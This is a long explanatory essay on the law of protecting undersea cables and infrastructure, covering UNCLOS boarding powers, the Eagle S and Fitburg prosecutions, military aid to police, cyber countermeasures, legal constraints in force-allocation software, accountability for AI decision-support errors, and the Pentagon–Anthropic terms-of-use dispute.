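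Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Each member must then help with "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include armed force. NATO has invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Invoking it would not remove the need for parliamentary approval where a country's constitution requires it, or give a soldier the power to arrest a saboteur. Article 6 lists the targets Article 5 covers, including the members' territory and their forces, ships and aircraft in certain areas. A seabed cable outside territorial waters does not obviously fit that list.

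### Who may stop a ship

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) divides the sea into zones, and a navy's powers depend on which zone a ship is in. Outside territorial waters, a ship is normally under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. In the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state has rights over resources but only limited power over foreign ships.

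| Zone | Who may board a foreign merchant ship suspected of damaging a cable | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, out to 12 nautical miles | The coastal state's authorities, and its navy if domestic law allows | Special rules for a crime committed before the ship came in |
| EEZ | The flag state, or another state with its consent; a warship that reasonably suspects the ship has no nationality | The coastal state has no express power to board over a cable between two countries |
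| High seas | As in the EEZ | Cable damage is not among the grounds for boarding |

Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through the territorial sea. Interfering with the coastal state's communications or other installations makes the passage non-innocent, and Article 25 allows the coastal state to take the steps needed to prevent it. Article 27 restricts arrests on passing ships but makes an exception when the consequences of the offence extend to the coastal state, as they would if its own cable broke. But the same article generally prevents an arrest for a crime committed before the ship entered the territorial sea if the ship comes from a foreign port and is only passing through. A captain who cuts a cable in the EEZ and then crosses the territorial sea may therefore be safer from arrest than one who cuts it within the territorial sea.

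In the EEZ, the coastal state's powers depend on what lies on the seabed. It has exclusive jurisdiction over wind farms and drilling platforms and can declare safety zones around them. Most legal scholars do not extend this to cables that link two countries. A gas pipeline is better protected in one respect, because a leak pollutes the sea, and the coastal state can enforce environmental law against a ship that causes or threatens serious pollution. If a ship breaks a law that the coastal state may enforce in the EEZ and then flees, the state's authorities can pursue it onto the high seas, provided they ordered it to stop while it was still in the EEZ and never broke off the chase.

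The high seas matter more for cables in the Atlantic than in the Baltic, which has no high seas because the coastal states' zones meet. On the high seas, Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on grounds such as piracy, slave trading or a lack of nationality. Foreign warships are immune from boarding in every zone, so a naval survey ship above a cable calls for diplomacy and close watching.

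Because their power to board in the EEZ is doubtful, the Finnish authorities have asked or ordered ships to come closer to shore. According to *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, they urged the crew of the tanker *Eagle S* to enter the territorial sea, where the Defence Forces and Coast Guard boarded it. This method depends on the captain obeying. In May 2025 the tanker *Jaguar* refused a similar order from an Estonian warship. The Estonians suspected it had no valid nationality, which would have given them grounds to board, but they decided only to escort it. Russia sent a fighter jet that violated Estonian airspace, and the *Jaguar* sailed on into Russian waters.

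Lack of nationality is now the most common ground for acting against a ship without a flag state's consent. *European Nations Issue Warning to Russia-Linked Shadow Fleet* (Soon, 2026) reports that 14 European countries warned in January 2026 that they would treat tankers as stateless unless they sailed under a single flag with valid safety and insurance documents. The signatories include Britain, Germany and all the Nordic and Baltic states (Danish Maritime Authority, *Coastal States Warn of Threats to Maritime Safety*, 2026). Some had already acted on this basis. Estonia held the tanker *Kiwala* for two weeks in April 2025 after inspectors found 40 deficiencies. Five months later, French forces boarded the same ship, by then renamed *Boracay*, and France charged its captain with disobeying their orders. gCaptain reported in November 2026 that Norway had detained a Chinese-owned heavy-lift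 ship over a false flag registration.

A ship's lack of nationality can be grounds for a navy to board it, but is not evidence that the crew damaged anything. Problems with a ship's papers also do not determine what the navy may do with the crew. In *Medvedyev v France* (2010), the French navy had boarded a Cambodian-flagged ship with Cambodia's agreement and confined the crew during the 13-day voyage to France. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the agreement covered the ship but did not clearly cover detaining the crew.

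### The *Eagle S* in court

Finland seized the *Eagle S* on 26 December 2024. A week later a court refused the owner's request to release the ship, according to Marine Link's *Finland Court Upholds Oil Tanker Seizure; Subsea Cable Sabotage Probe Continues* (2025). Prosecutors charged the master and two officers with aggravated criminal mischief and aggravated interference with communications.

On 3 October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the charges for lack of jurisdiction. The judges accepted that Finland had suffered severe economic losses, and under Finnish law such losses can place an offence in Finland even if the offenders were outside the country. But Article 97 of UNCLOS reserves criminal proceedings over a collision or other "incident of navigation" to the flag state and the accused person's own country. The court found that the anchor fell because the gear securing it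 failed, and classed everything that followed as such an incident. Only the Cook Islands, as the flag state, and the officers' home countries, Georgia and India, could therefore prosecute. The court ordered the Finnish state to pay about €193,000 towards the defendants' legal costs.

The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal on 27 August 2026. Its reasoning has four steps, according to the summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case law.

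1. The consequences occurred in Finland, so the alleged offences took place there as well as on board. Under the principle of territorial jurisdiction, Finland can try them.
2. The Cook Islands also have jurisdiction as the flag state. Article 92 gives a flag state exclusive jurisdiction over its ships but does not stop Finland from applying its criminal law to an offence also committed in Finland.
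3. Article 97 would block the trial if this were an incident of navigation. The court accepted that the unexpected fall of the anchor could be one. But the officers then gave the authorities false information about the anchors and kept sailing for more than three hours without slowing down or checking them. Taken as a whole, these events were no longer comparable to an accident.
4. Two countries can therefore hold the trial. Article 59 calls for an equitable solution to such conflicts over the EEZ, and the court chose Finland because of the extent of the harm there.

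The third step makes the authorities' call at 3.20 pm legally important. Until then, the ship's officers could plausibly say they were dealing with an accident, but the call warned them, and their answer counted against them. A duty officer who questions a suspicious ship should therefore record the exact words and the time, even if the call has no other effect.

The reasoning applies less easily to EstLink 2, the power cable, which failed almost three hours before the call. The court noted that the other four cables would have survived if the crew had stopped and checked the anchors. It did not treat EstLink 2 separately, but the defence could argue that damage done before that warning was accidental.

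The case is now back before the District Court for a decision on the merits. The Maritime Executive noted that the Supreme Court could still overturn the appeal ruling. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that a conviction may also be hard to enforce because all three men have left Finland.

### The *Fitburg* and the *Newnew Polar Bear*

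The *Fitburg* trial tested Finnish jurisdiction again within weeks. The Helsinki District Court held that it could try the captain and the boatswain because the offences were intentional and had consequences in Finland (Perälä, 2026, *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*). Demokraatti reports two findings that separate this case from the *Eagle S*: the anchor's locking mechanism worked, and the crew had raised the anchor when the ship left St Petersburg. The court could therefore treat the dragging as deliberate from the start, without relying on what the crew did after a warning.

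The captain received three years and six months in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. They must also jointly pay about €1.9 million in damages. Unlike the officers of the *Eagle S*, they had remained in Finland under travel bans. The captain's lawyer said he would appeal, according to gCaptain, so a higher court may disagree about jurisdiction. Finland has released the ship.

The flag state kept control in the case of the *Newnew Polar Bear*, a ship registered in Hong Kong that damaged the Balticconnector gas pipeline in October 2023. *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (Mok, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Hong Kong dropped the criminal damage charge against the ship's captain on 18 November 2026 because they could not locate key witnesses. He had been in detention since 2024. He admitted two minor navigation offences, and the court fined him about $500 and ordered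 his deportation to mainland China. Repairs had cost between €35 million and €40 million. Mok takes the outcome as proof that the affected countries should prosecute such cases themselves.

The result supports that view, although Article 97 has a purpose. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court let Turkey prosecute a French officer after a collision on the high seas. Shipping countries considered it unfair that crews could face prosecution by any country whose ship they hit. Later treaties let only the flag state and the officer's home country prosecute such cases. The two Finnish decisions preserve that protection for real accidents. But whether an incident is an accident or a crime depends on what the crew knew, and the authorities seldom know that before they board. Both decisions also concern who may try a crew, and neither gives a navy a general right to board in the EEZ.

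### Soldiers on land in Germany, Britain and Finland

On land, the state is acting on its own territory, so the difficult questions are about domestic law. The three countries below all put the police in charge of ordinary sabotage cases but differ in how much they let soldiers do.

| | Germany | United Kingdom | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A civilian authority, usually in one of the 16 states | A civilian authority, through its government department | The police |
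| Who approves | The armed forces for technical help; the federal government for an emergency across several states | Normally a defence minister | The Defence Forces; requests that may involve military weapons go to a higher level |
| What soldiers may do | Mostly unarmed support; armed tasks only where the constitution allows them | Support the police or guard sites, without police powers | Support the police, under police direction |
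| Main legal basis | Basic Law, Articles 35 and 87a | Royal prerogative and common law; Emergency Powers Act 1964, section 2; Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Act on the Defence Forces' executive assistance to the police (342/2022) |

Germany has the strictest rules. Article 87a of its constitution, the Basic Law, allows the armed forces to act for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it. Article 35 permits ordinary assistance between authorities, such as lending a truck or a tent, and deployment after a natural disaster or an especially grave accident. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2012 that soldiers may use military weapons in such a deployment only as a last resort, in exceptional and catastrophic situations. Damage to two substations would be very unlikely to qualify. Article 87a also permits soldiers to protect civilian sites during a formally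 declared state of tension, or when the existence of the state or its democratic order is in imminent danger and the police are not enough. A German headquarters therefore could not simply copy Poland's deployment of 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure.

Britain relies more on custom than on statute. To get military help, a civilian authority must normally show that it lacks the capability and cannot get it from another authority or a company. Section 2 of the Emergency Powers Act 1964 lets the Defence Council assign service personnel to urgent work of national importance. Soldiers receive no special powers of arrest. In England and Wales, section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 lets them, like anyone else, use reasonable force to prevent a crime. After the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017, soldiers took over guard duties at important sites so that armed police could patrol elsewhere. This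 is a good model for force allocation because it frees a scarce unit for the task that only it may do.

Finland's 2022 Act replaced a law from 1980. The police can get military helicopters, vehicles and specialists fairly easily, which helps to explain why military helicopters took part in the *Fitburg* operation while the police led it. A separate law, the Territorial Surveillance Act (755/2000), governs the response to violations of Finnish territory. Since 2017 it has also covered soldiers without insignia, a change Finland made after Russia's seizure of Crimea. Finland also held a vessel-boarding drill in September 2026.

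Drones strain these arrangements because they can fly over a site before a formal request is complete. Section 14 of Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to divert an aircraft, force it to land, threaten force or fire warning shots. In November 2025 the federal cabinet approved a bill to let them shoot at drones as a last resort. In October 2025 the British defence secretary announced powers for military personnel to shoot down drones over military bases. A power limited to bases would not cover a civilian power station, so the staff need to know what each law covers as well as whether it has changed.

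### Lawful responses in cyberspace

A cyber team can do much the same technical work in three different legal positions. On its own networks, the armed force acts as the owner and may block traffic, remove an intruder and rebuild machines within the limits of domestic law, such as rules on staff privacy. It does not need to know who the intruder is.

To work on a company's network, the team needs the owner's consent and whatever request domestic law requires for military help. Consent matters because section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and Germany's criminal code has similar offences. In the worked example, the port's permission to search its email server does not cover the cranes, which may belong to another company. The team needs evidence of an intrusion but, again, does not need to attribute it to a state.

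Acting on foreign systems is much harder to justify. The server used in an attack may be in a third country and belong to a hospital that is unaware of the attack. The host country can consent to a takedown or carry it out itself. Without that consent, each possible justification requires different evidence.

| Response | What it requires | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats | A political decision | No legal minimum |
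| Countermeasure | A breach of international law by the state that the response targets | The state's own organs did it, or it instructed, directed or controlled those who did |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, with no other way to avert it | None, but the response must not seriously harm another state's essential interests |
| Self-defence | An armed attack | Convincing evidence of who is responsible |

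No treaty or court has expressed these standards as percentages. The 32% probability of foreign orders in the earlier example of two fires would be far too low to justify a countermeasure. A state that retaliates against the wrong country itself breaches international law, even if its analysts sincerely believed their estimate.

The United Kingdom accepts that international law bans coercive intervention and the use of force, but not that a cyber operation can break the law by violating sovereignty alone. France, Germany and Finland hold that it can. British lawyers could therefore approve a covert operation on a foreign server that Finnish lawyers would reject.

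### Putting legal limits into allocation software

In the worked case, the legal adviser forbade the use of the helicopter against the ship, and the software dropped the pairing. This is too crude, because the law rarely forbids the helicopter itself. Its crew may photograph a foreign ship's anchor chain in the EEZ, but might not be allowed to lower a boarding team. The software therefore needs a third index for the action. Instead of x(i,j), it chooses x(i,j,a), which is 1 if unit j goes to incident i to carry out action a. Each combination gets a legal status, and the entries might look like this.

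| Unit and action | Status | Consent needed | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter photographs the ship in the EEZ | Allowed | None | Next legal review |
| Helicopter lowers a boarding team in the EEZ | Refer to the legal adviser | Flag state, unless the ship appears stateless | Single case |
| Patrol ship carries police to board in the territorial sea | Allowed on request | Police | 6 pm today |
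| Platoon guards the rail bridge with weapons | Forbidden until approved | The authority named in national law | Friday midnight |
| Cyber team searches the port's email server | Allowed with consent | Port company | 72 hours after signature |

The solver may choose an action only if every required consent is on file and will still be valid when the task ends. If the police request expires at 6 pm and the patrol ship would finish at 6.40, the staff need an extension before it sails.

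For a moving ship, the software should look up the maritime zone the ship will be in when forces arrive. A ship three nautical miles inside the territorial sea and heading out at ten knots will cross the boundary in 18 minutes. A helicopter that needs 20 minutes would arrive when the power to board had probably lapsed, unless the authorities had already begun a lawful pursuit.

The software can also show which permissions are worth seeking. In the worked case, permission to use the helicopter against the ship would be worth up to 6.6 points. If another permission would add only 1 point, the liaison officer should seek the helicopter permission first. A dozen incidents, thirty units and three actions give 1,080 combinations, too many for a lawyer to review during an incident. The software could send the lawyer only the combinations that appear in the best few plans, together with the facts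 needed to review them, such as the ship's flag, its position and the age of each record.

A clear legal prohibition should remove an option from the software's choices, not just subtract a penalty from its score. Penalties make many optimisation problems easier to solve, but they would allow the solver to choose an unlawful option whenever its benefit exceeded the penalty. For example, if using the helicopter unlawfully carried a penalty of 5 points, the solver would still choose it, since it gains 6.6. Raising the penalty would not solve the problem, because a sufficiently valuable cable would still outweigh it.

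### Why necessity and proportionality are hard to encode

A table can record that a ship is in the EEZ or that a request expires at six, but it cannot record in advance whether force will be necessary, because that depends on what else the enforcing ship's crew could try at the time. In *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that authorities stopping a ship must avoid force as far as possible, and may use no more than is reasonable and necessary. They should first signal the ship to stop, then try other measures such as shots across the bow, and give a warning before using force against the ship itself. Software could display that sequence, but someone at the scene has to decide when a step has failed. The crew being stopped may fail to respond to the radio because they are hostile, nobody on the bridge understands English, or they are fighting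 a fire.

Proportionality also has different meanings in different areas of law. The proportionality of a countermeasure depends on the injury suffered and the seriousness of the breach. In the law of armed conflict, commanders compare expected civilian harm with military advantage. Under human rights law, police ordinarily may not protect property by killing someone who threatens nobody. If a decision support system recorded only "proportionate: yes", it would not show which test the adviser had applied.

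The score p × v × e also cannot replace the judgement, because it omits the harm that the unit may do. Adding a number for the crew's lives would let the optimiser trade them against a cable. A better display would show the commander the distance to the next cable, the warnings already sent and the less forceful options still available. The commander and the legal adviser would then write down their reasons, and reconsider them if the crew raised the anchor.

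### Old tables and differing allies

A court ruling can make an entry in a legal table wrong. If an adviser had recorded after October 2025 that Finland could not try a foreign crew for anchor damage in its EEZ, the entry would have matched the latest judgment until the appeal ruling of 27 August 2026. Officers who still relied on it after that date might have let witnesses leave or failed to save a recording of the call. The corrected entry would also become wrong if the Supreme Court reversed the appeal ruling.

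An outdated permission can lead to an unlawful boarding or shooting, which people will notice, but an outdated prohibition is harder to notice because the solver never proposes the option. Each entry in the table therefore needs its statute or judgment, the date of the last review, the reviewer's name and a note of any pending appeal or bill. When an entry is overdue for review, its status should change to "refer to the legal adviser". This works only if an adviser is on call at all hours and reviews are frequent enough that a large share of the entries does not expire at once.

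Software for an allied headquarters needs a separate set of legal rules for each country, because each unit remains bound by its national law. Outside German territorial waters, the Federal Police Act gives the police most of Germany's law enforcement tasks at sea. A German frigate may be the closest ship to a damaged cable but have nobody on board whom German law allows to search the suspect ship. Applying the strictest country's rules to every ship would be simple, but it would leave some ships' legal powers unused. With separate rules, the software can propose that the frigate follow and film the suspect ship while a coast guard vessel from the coastal state brings the boarding team.

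Governments may keep some national restrictions secret, even from their allies. The table could then list a unit as unavailable for boarding without giving the reason, and name a national officer who can confirm this. The staff should ask that officer before the unit sails, because if the unit refused only after reaching the ship, they would lose both the boarding and the time in which they could have sent another unit.

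## Who answers for a wrong deployment

Suppose a headquarters has one patrol ship free. At 1 am its software flags a slow freighter in the north as probably hostile and recommends sending the ship. The commander, who has the legal power to send it, agrees. The freighter turns out to have engine trouble. At 2 am another vessel cuts a cable in the south, where no patrol can arrive in time, and thousands of people lose their internet connection.

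A wrong deployment may be nobody's fault, because most alerts about rare attacks are false and a sensible decision can turn out badly. Whether anyone is to blame depends on why the software raised the alarm and who could have noticed the problem.

| Who | A fault that would matter | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Ignored a note on the screen that the ship data were three hours old | Reprimand, loss of command or a charge of neglecting a duty |
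| Staff | Did not pass on a warning call from the southern cable's owner | The same, though usually milder |
| Ministry | Put the software into service without testing it on local traffic | Criticism in parliament, perhaps a minister's resignation |
| State | Boarded the innocent freighter and delayed it for a week | Compensation to the freighter's owner |
| Data provider | Sold old ship positions as live ones | Damages under its contract, often up to a fixed limit |
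| Supplier | Released an update with a fault it knew about | Damages under its contract, perhaps loss of the contract |

### Discipline, courts and parliament

Military discipline affects the commander and staff most directly. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, and American military law also punishes neglect of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that the officer fell below the expected standard, and the lost cable alone does not prove that. A commander who made a careless decision is more likely to lose the post than to face a court martial.

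Ordinary criminal law is poorly suited to wrong deployments. The people who cut the cable are the main suspects, and a misjudgement about where to send a ship is rarely a crime in itself. A manslaughter charge would require a death and very serious negligence. War crimes law does not apply because there is no armed conflict. An officer would probably be in more legal danger for altering the log afterwards than for sending the ship to the wrong place.

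Between states, a navy's conduct counts as its country's conduct, and the country cannot excuse a breach of international law by blaming its software. A claim still requires a breach, and no treaty obliges a country to protect a cable against every attack, so a neighbour at the other end would have a weak claim. The freighter's owner might have a stronger one. Under Article 110 of UNCLOS, a ship that a navy boards on a suspicion such as lack of nationality is entitled to compensation for its losses if the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it. The state could also be liable for its response to the cable attack if the attack endangered lives, because European human rights law requires authorities to take reasonable steps against a real and immediate risk to life that they know of or ought to know of.

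The cable's owner could try to sue the government, but in England it would probably lose. Four teenagers died on a canoe trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and the company that ran the trip alleged that the coastguard had misdirected the rescuers. In *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport* (1997), the High Court held that the coastguard owed no duty of care in such a case. The cable's owner would also have to prove that the patrol ship could have prevented the damage. Had the ship stayed in a harbour 40 nautical miles from the southern cable, it would have needed 96 minutes to reach the cable at 25 knots, and the attackers might have left long before then.

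Claims against the companies depend mostly on their contracts with the government, and the cable's owner has no contract with the companies. A new EU directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury or damage to private property. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Boyle* decision (1988) protects a military supplier that followed the government's precise specifications and warned of the dangers it knew about.

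A parliamentary inquiry cannot convict anyone, but it can examine decisions that courts rarely consider. It could ask why the country had only one patrol ship available, who set the alert threshold and who decided how much each cable was worth. Ministers can also take responsibility without being personally at fault. The Dutch government resigned in 2002 after a report on the failure of the Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces had murdered thousands of men and boys in 1995.

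### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning software creates a "responsibility gap", an idea Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Its programmers cannot fully predict what it will do, and its users cannot fully control it, so it may seem unfair to blame either for its mistakes.

The usual answer is that the commander remains responsible. Trabucco and Larsen point out that a decision-support system only produces information, which a person must act on. They think commanders are unlikely to escape criminal responsibility just because they used such a system. This argument is weaker when the person barely checks the system's output. Trabucco and Larsen cite reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. In law, those personnel still made the decision. Experiments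 suggest that people feel less responsible when a screen offers only one option, but this does not change their legal duty.

The harder case is a fault that the commander could not have known about. Suppose the supplier installed an update the evening before that made the software misread the speed of freighters. The screen looked normal, and the software had worked well for a year. The law of armed conflict places the duty on the commander, but it also protects the commander here. Trabucco and Larsen explain that it judges decisions by the information available at the time. Judges at Nuremberg found that the German general Lothar Rendulic's destruction of property was not criminal, because he had acted on his judgement and the information he had. A disciplinary court in peacetime would probably judge negligence in much the same way.

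So the reply settles who made the decision but not who is to blame. The commander must still explain the decision and report the fault. Blame moves to the people who could reasonably have found the fault, such as the engineers who skipped a test or the official who allowed untested updates. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to judge it properly. A ministry that withholds this information has a weak case for blaming the commander.

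The commander's protection also ends once there is reasonable doubt about the system's reliability, because at that point, according to Trabucco and Larsen, the commander must stop using it. One false alarm is not enough to raise that doubt. If the software normally produces seven a day, and they are independent of each other, chance alone will produce ten or more on about one day in six, but 20 or more in a day only about once in 60 years. A staff that counts its false alarms can therefore notice a bad update within a day or two, so it may be to blame if it misses one because it kept no count.

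Sometimes nobody could reasonably have found the fault. This also happens with engines and radars, and states pay any compensation they owe without finding a culprit. With software based on machine learning, investigators may also be unable to tell whether there was a fault at all. The alarm may have been one of the mistakes that even a well-designed detector makes. To find out, they need test results from before the incident and good records of that night.

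### Whether weapons reviews cover the software

Testing before an incident could include a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's more than 170 parties to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define these terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews.

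Buchan defines a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Software that helps find targets therefore needs a review, even if people make the final decision, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. The United States has not joined the treaty. It reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but not other means of warfare.

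Trabucco and Larsen's study, published by the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, finds no global consensus on whether Article 36 requires a legal review of decision-support software. They discuss a proposal to review software that makes it harder to comply with the law of armed conflict, is integral to military decisions, gives commanders information they can act on and contributes to offensive operations. The patrol-ship software is clearly integral to decisions and gives commanders information they can act on, but in peacetime it doesn't contribute to offensive operations, so Article 36 probably doesn't cover it. A platform that also recommends targets in war probably does need a review, at least for that function.

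Trabucco and Larsen object that the proposal overlooks normal military procurement, which already involves extensive testing and could include a legal review designed for software that is not a weapon. This suggestion is practical but depends on the testing taking place. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test and validate it. Engineers may also test whether the software detects ships but not whether it correctly identifies who is allowed to board them.

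A state can review the patrol-ship software voluntarily. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) supports a "functional approach", in which lawyers look at what a system does and which rules of international law apply, whether or not it counts as a weapon. They could check whether the patrol-ship software uses the right maritime boundaries, whether it warns the user when legal permissions have expired and whether it tends to omit lawful but less forceful options. Trabucco and Larsen also recommend that Denmark assess AI command systems against the EU's voluntary checklist for trustworthy AI.

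The reviewers must also decide when to repeat the review. Buchan argues that a state must do so when the system changes materially or when the state's obligations under international law change. If the software had only displayed ship tracks, adding a function that recommends which ship to send would be a material change, but a new colour scheme would not. A new language model is harder to classify because it may change the advice without changing how the screen looks. The Lieber Institute notes that buying AI can be more like buying a service than buying goods, because the supplier keeps changing it. A sensible compromise would be to run a fixed set of test incidents after every update and consult lawyers if the recommendations change noticeably.

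### European, NATO and American rules

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the patrol-ship software if only the navy uses it. If the police or a coast guard use the same software for law enforcement, even temporarily, the Act covers that use. A coast guard that uses the software to protect cables might claim the national security exemption, but that claim would be hard to defend if it also used the software to catch smugglers.

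Such overlap is realistic. Trabucco and Larsen note that the Danish police already use Palantir technology, for which Denmark changed its law, and that the Danish army explored Palantir's technology before turning to Systematic.

The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including software that dispatches emergency responders, including police, or prioritizes their calls. A tool that recommends which police boat to send to a damaged cable could well qualify. One that only flags slow ships probably would not, unless it also profiled people. The authority using a high-risk system must have trained people oversee it and must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since the investigation and trial in the *Fitburg* case took ten months.

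These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, as Leaseurope (2026) reports. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The Act's ban on predicting solely from a profile that someone will commit a crime has applied since February 2025, so a police tool may not rate a sailor as a likely saboteur from a profile alone.

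NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. They cover all military AI, including the patrol-ship software, and call for clear human responsibility. But they are political commitments, so a cable owner could not sue a government for breaking them.

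American policy has moved towards faster adoption. The Department of War (2026), in its memorandum of 9 January, tells officials to make the newest AI models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and lists testing among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". The department states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be reasonable in a race with a rival power, but a headquarters that handles a few unusual incidents a month would have little time to learn how each model fails if it received a new one every few weeks.

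| Rule | Binding? | Only weapons? | Does it cover the patrol-ship software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, for states that have joined the treaty | Also means and methods of warfare | Probably not in peacetime |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | No, and it excludes purely military use | Only if civilian authorities use it; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| NATO's principles | No | No | Yes |
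| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Yes, inside the department | Yes, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No |
| US memorandum of January 2026 | Yes, inside the department | No | Yes, if American forces use it |

### The records an inquiry needs

None of these rules guarantees that investigators can reconstruct the night of the attack. To do so, they would need five kinds of record:

- **Inputs:** the ship tracks, fault reports, rosters and site values that the software had at 1 am, with the age of each.
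- **Versions:** the exact model, rules and alert threshold in use, the instructions that the platform gave to any language model, and the date of the last update.
- **Options shown:** what the commander saw, in what order and with what warnings.
- **Reasons:** why the commander agreed, whom the staff called and when.
- **Overrides:** the recommendations that officers had changed or refused in earlier months, and how those cases ended.

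The overrides show whether the commander's approval was a real check. If officers had accepted all of the last 500 recommendations, including many that were wrong, approval had probably become a formality. Investigators also need the supplier's list of known faults. In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. When some later sued, the Post Office at first resisted handing over the log of known errors kept by the supplier, Fujitsu.

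Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in a military case. The inputs may reveal where a hidden sensor is, or come from an ally that must consent before anyone else sees them. The supplier may call its model a trade secret. A judge or a small parliamentary committee with security clearance could examine the full record and publish a summary. The public would then have to trust people who cannot show all their evidence, but that is better than an inquiry limited to what the ministry chooses to release.

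Even a complete record may not be enough if the model has changed. A headquarters that replaced its model every month would replace it about ten times during an investigation as long as the *Fitburg* case. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep a working copy of every version used in operations. Because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, investigators should run the case many times. With 100 runs, they could estimate to within about ten percentage points how often the model recommends the northern freighter. If it does so in 95 runs, the original recommendation was not a chance result, and they can change one input at a time to find the cause.

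### Foreign suppliers and their terms of use

A government can keep such records only if its contracts allow it. The Lieber Institute reports that contractual and proprietary obstacles already make it harder for states and companies to share information. Many European armed forces also buy from American companies, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that these companies control, even when it is stored abroad. NATO reduces this risk by keeping the data in its Maven system on its own servers. But controlling the data does not give a country control over updates, licences or the choice of model.

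A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company behind the language model Claude, shows how terms of use can limit what a customer does with a model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025. The terms of use permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

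On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found sufficient grounds for treating continued use of Claude in the department's systems as a security risk.

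Neither of the disputed restrictions would have affected the patrol-ship software. The case also provides little evidence that a supplier could switch off a model during an operation. According to the court, the limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude and no backdoor into the deployed system. The practical problem was replacing the model. MeriTalk (2026) reports that in June, more than three months after the president's order, a senior official said the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the transition.

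The January memorandum required the Pentagon to include a clause permitting "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts within 180 days. The clause removes the supplier's veto, so the law and the department set the limits. The model may still be unsuitable for some lawful tasks, and a commander would still need to know what the supplier considers unsafe.

A smaller country has less bargaining power and could lose a model over a dispute it has no part in. If a European command platform came from an American defence contractor and relied on Claude, an order to that contractor could force a change of model in Europe too. A platform that supports several models makes such a change easier, although staff would have to repeat their tests. An open-weight model running on the country's own computers offers more protection, because the supplier cannot withdraw a copy the country already holds. But the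 ministry would then have to maintain and test the model itself, and would bear more of the blame if the patrol ship went the wrong way.
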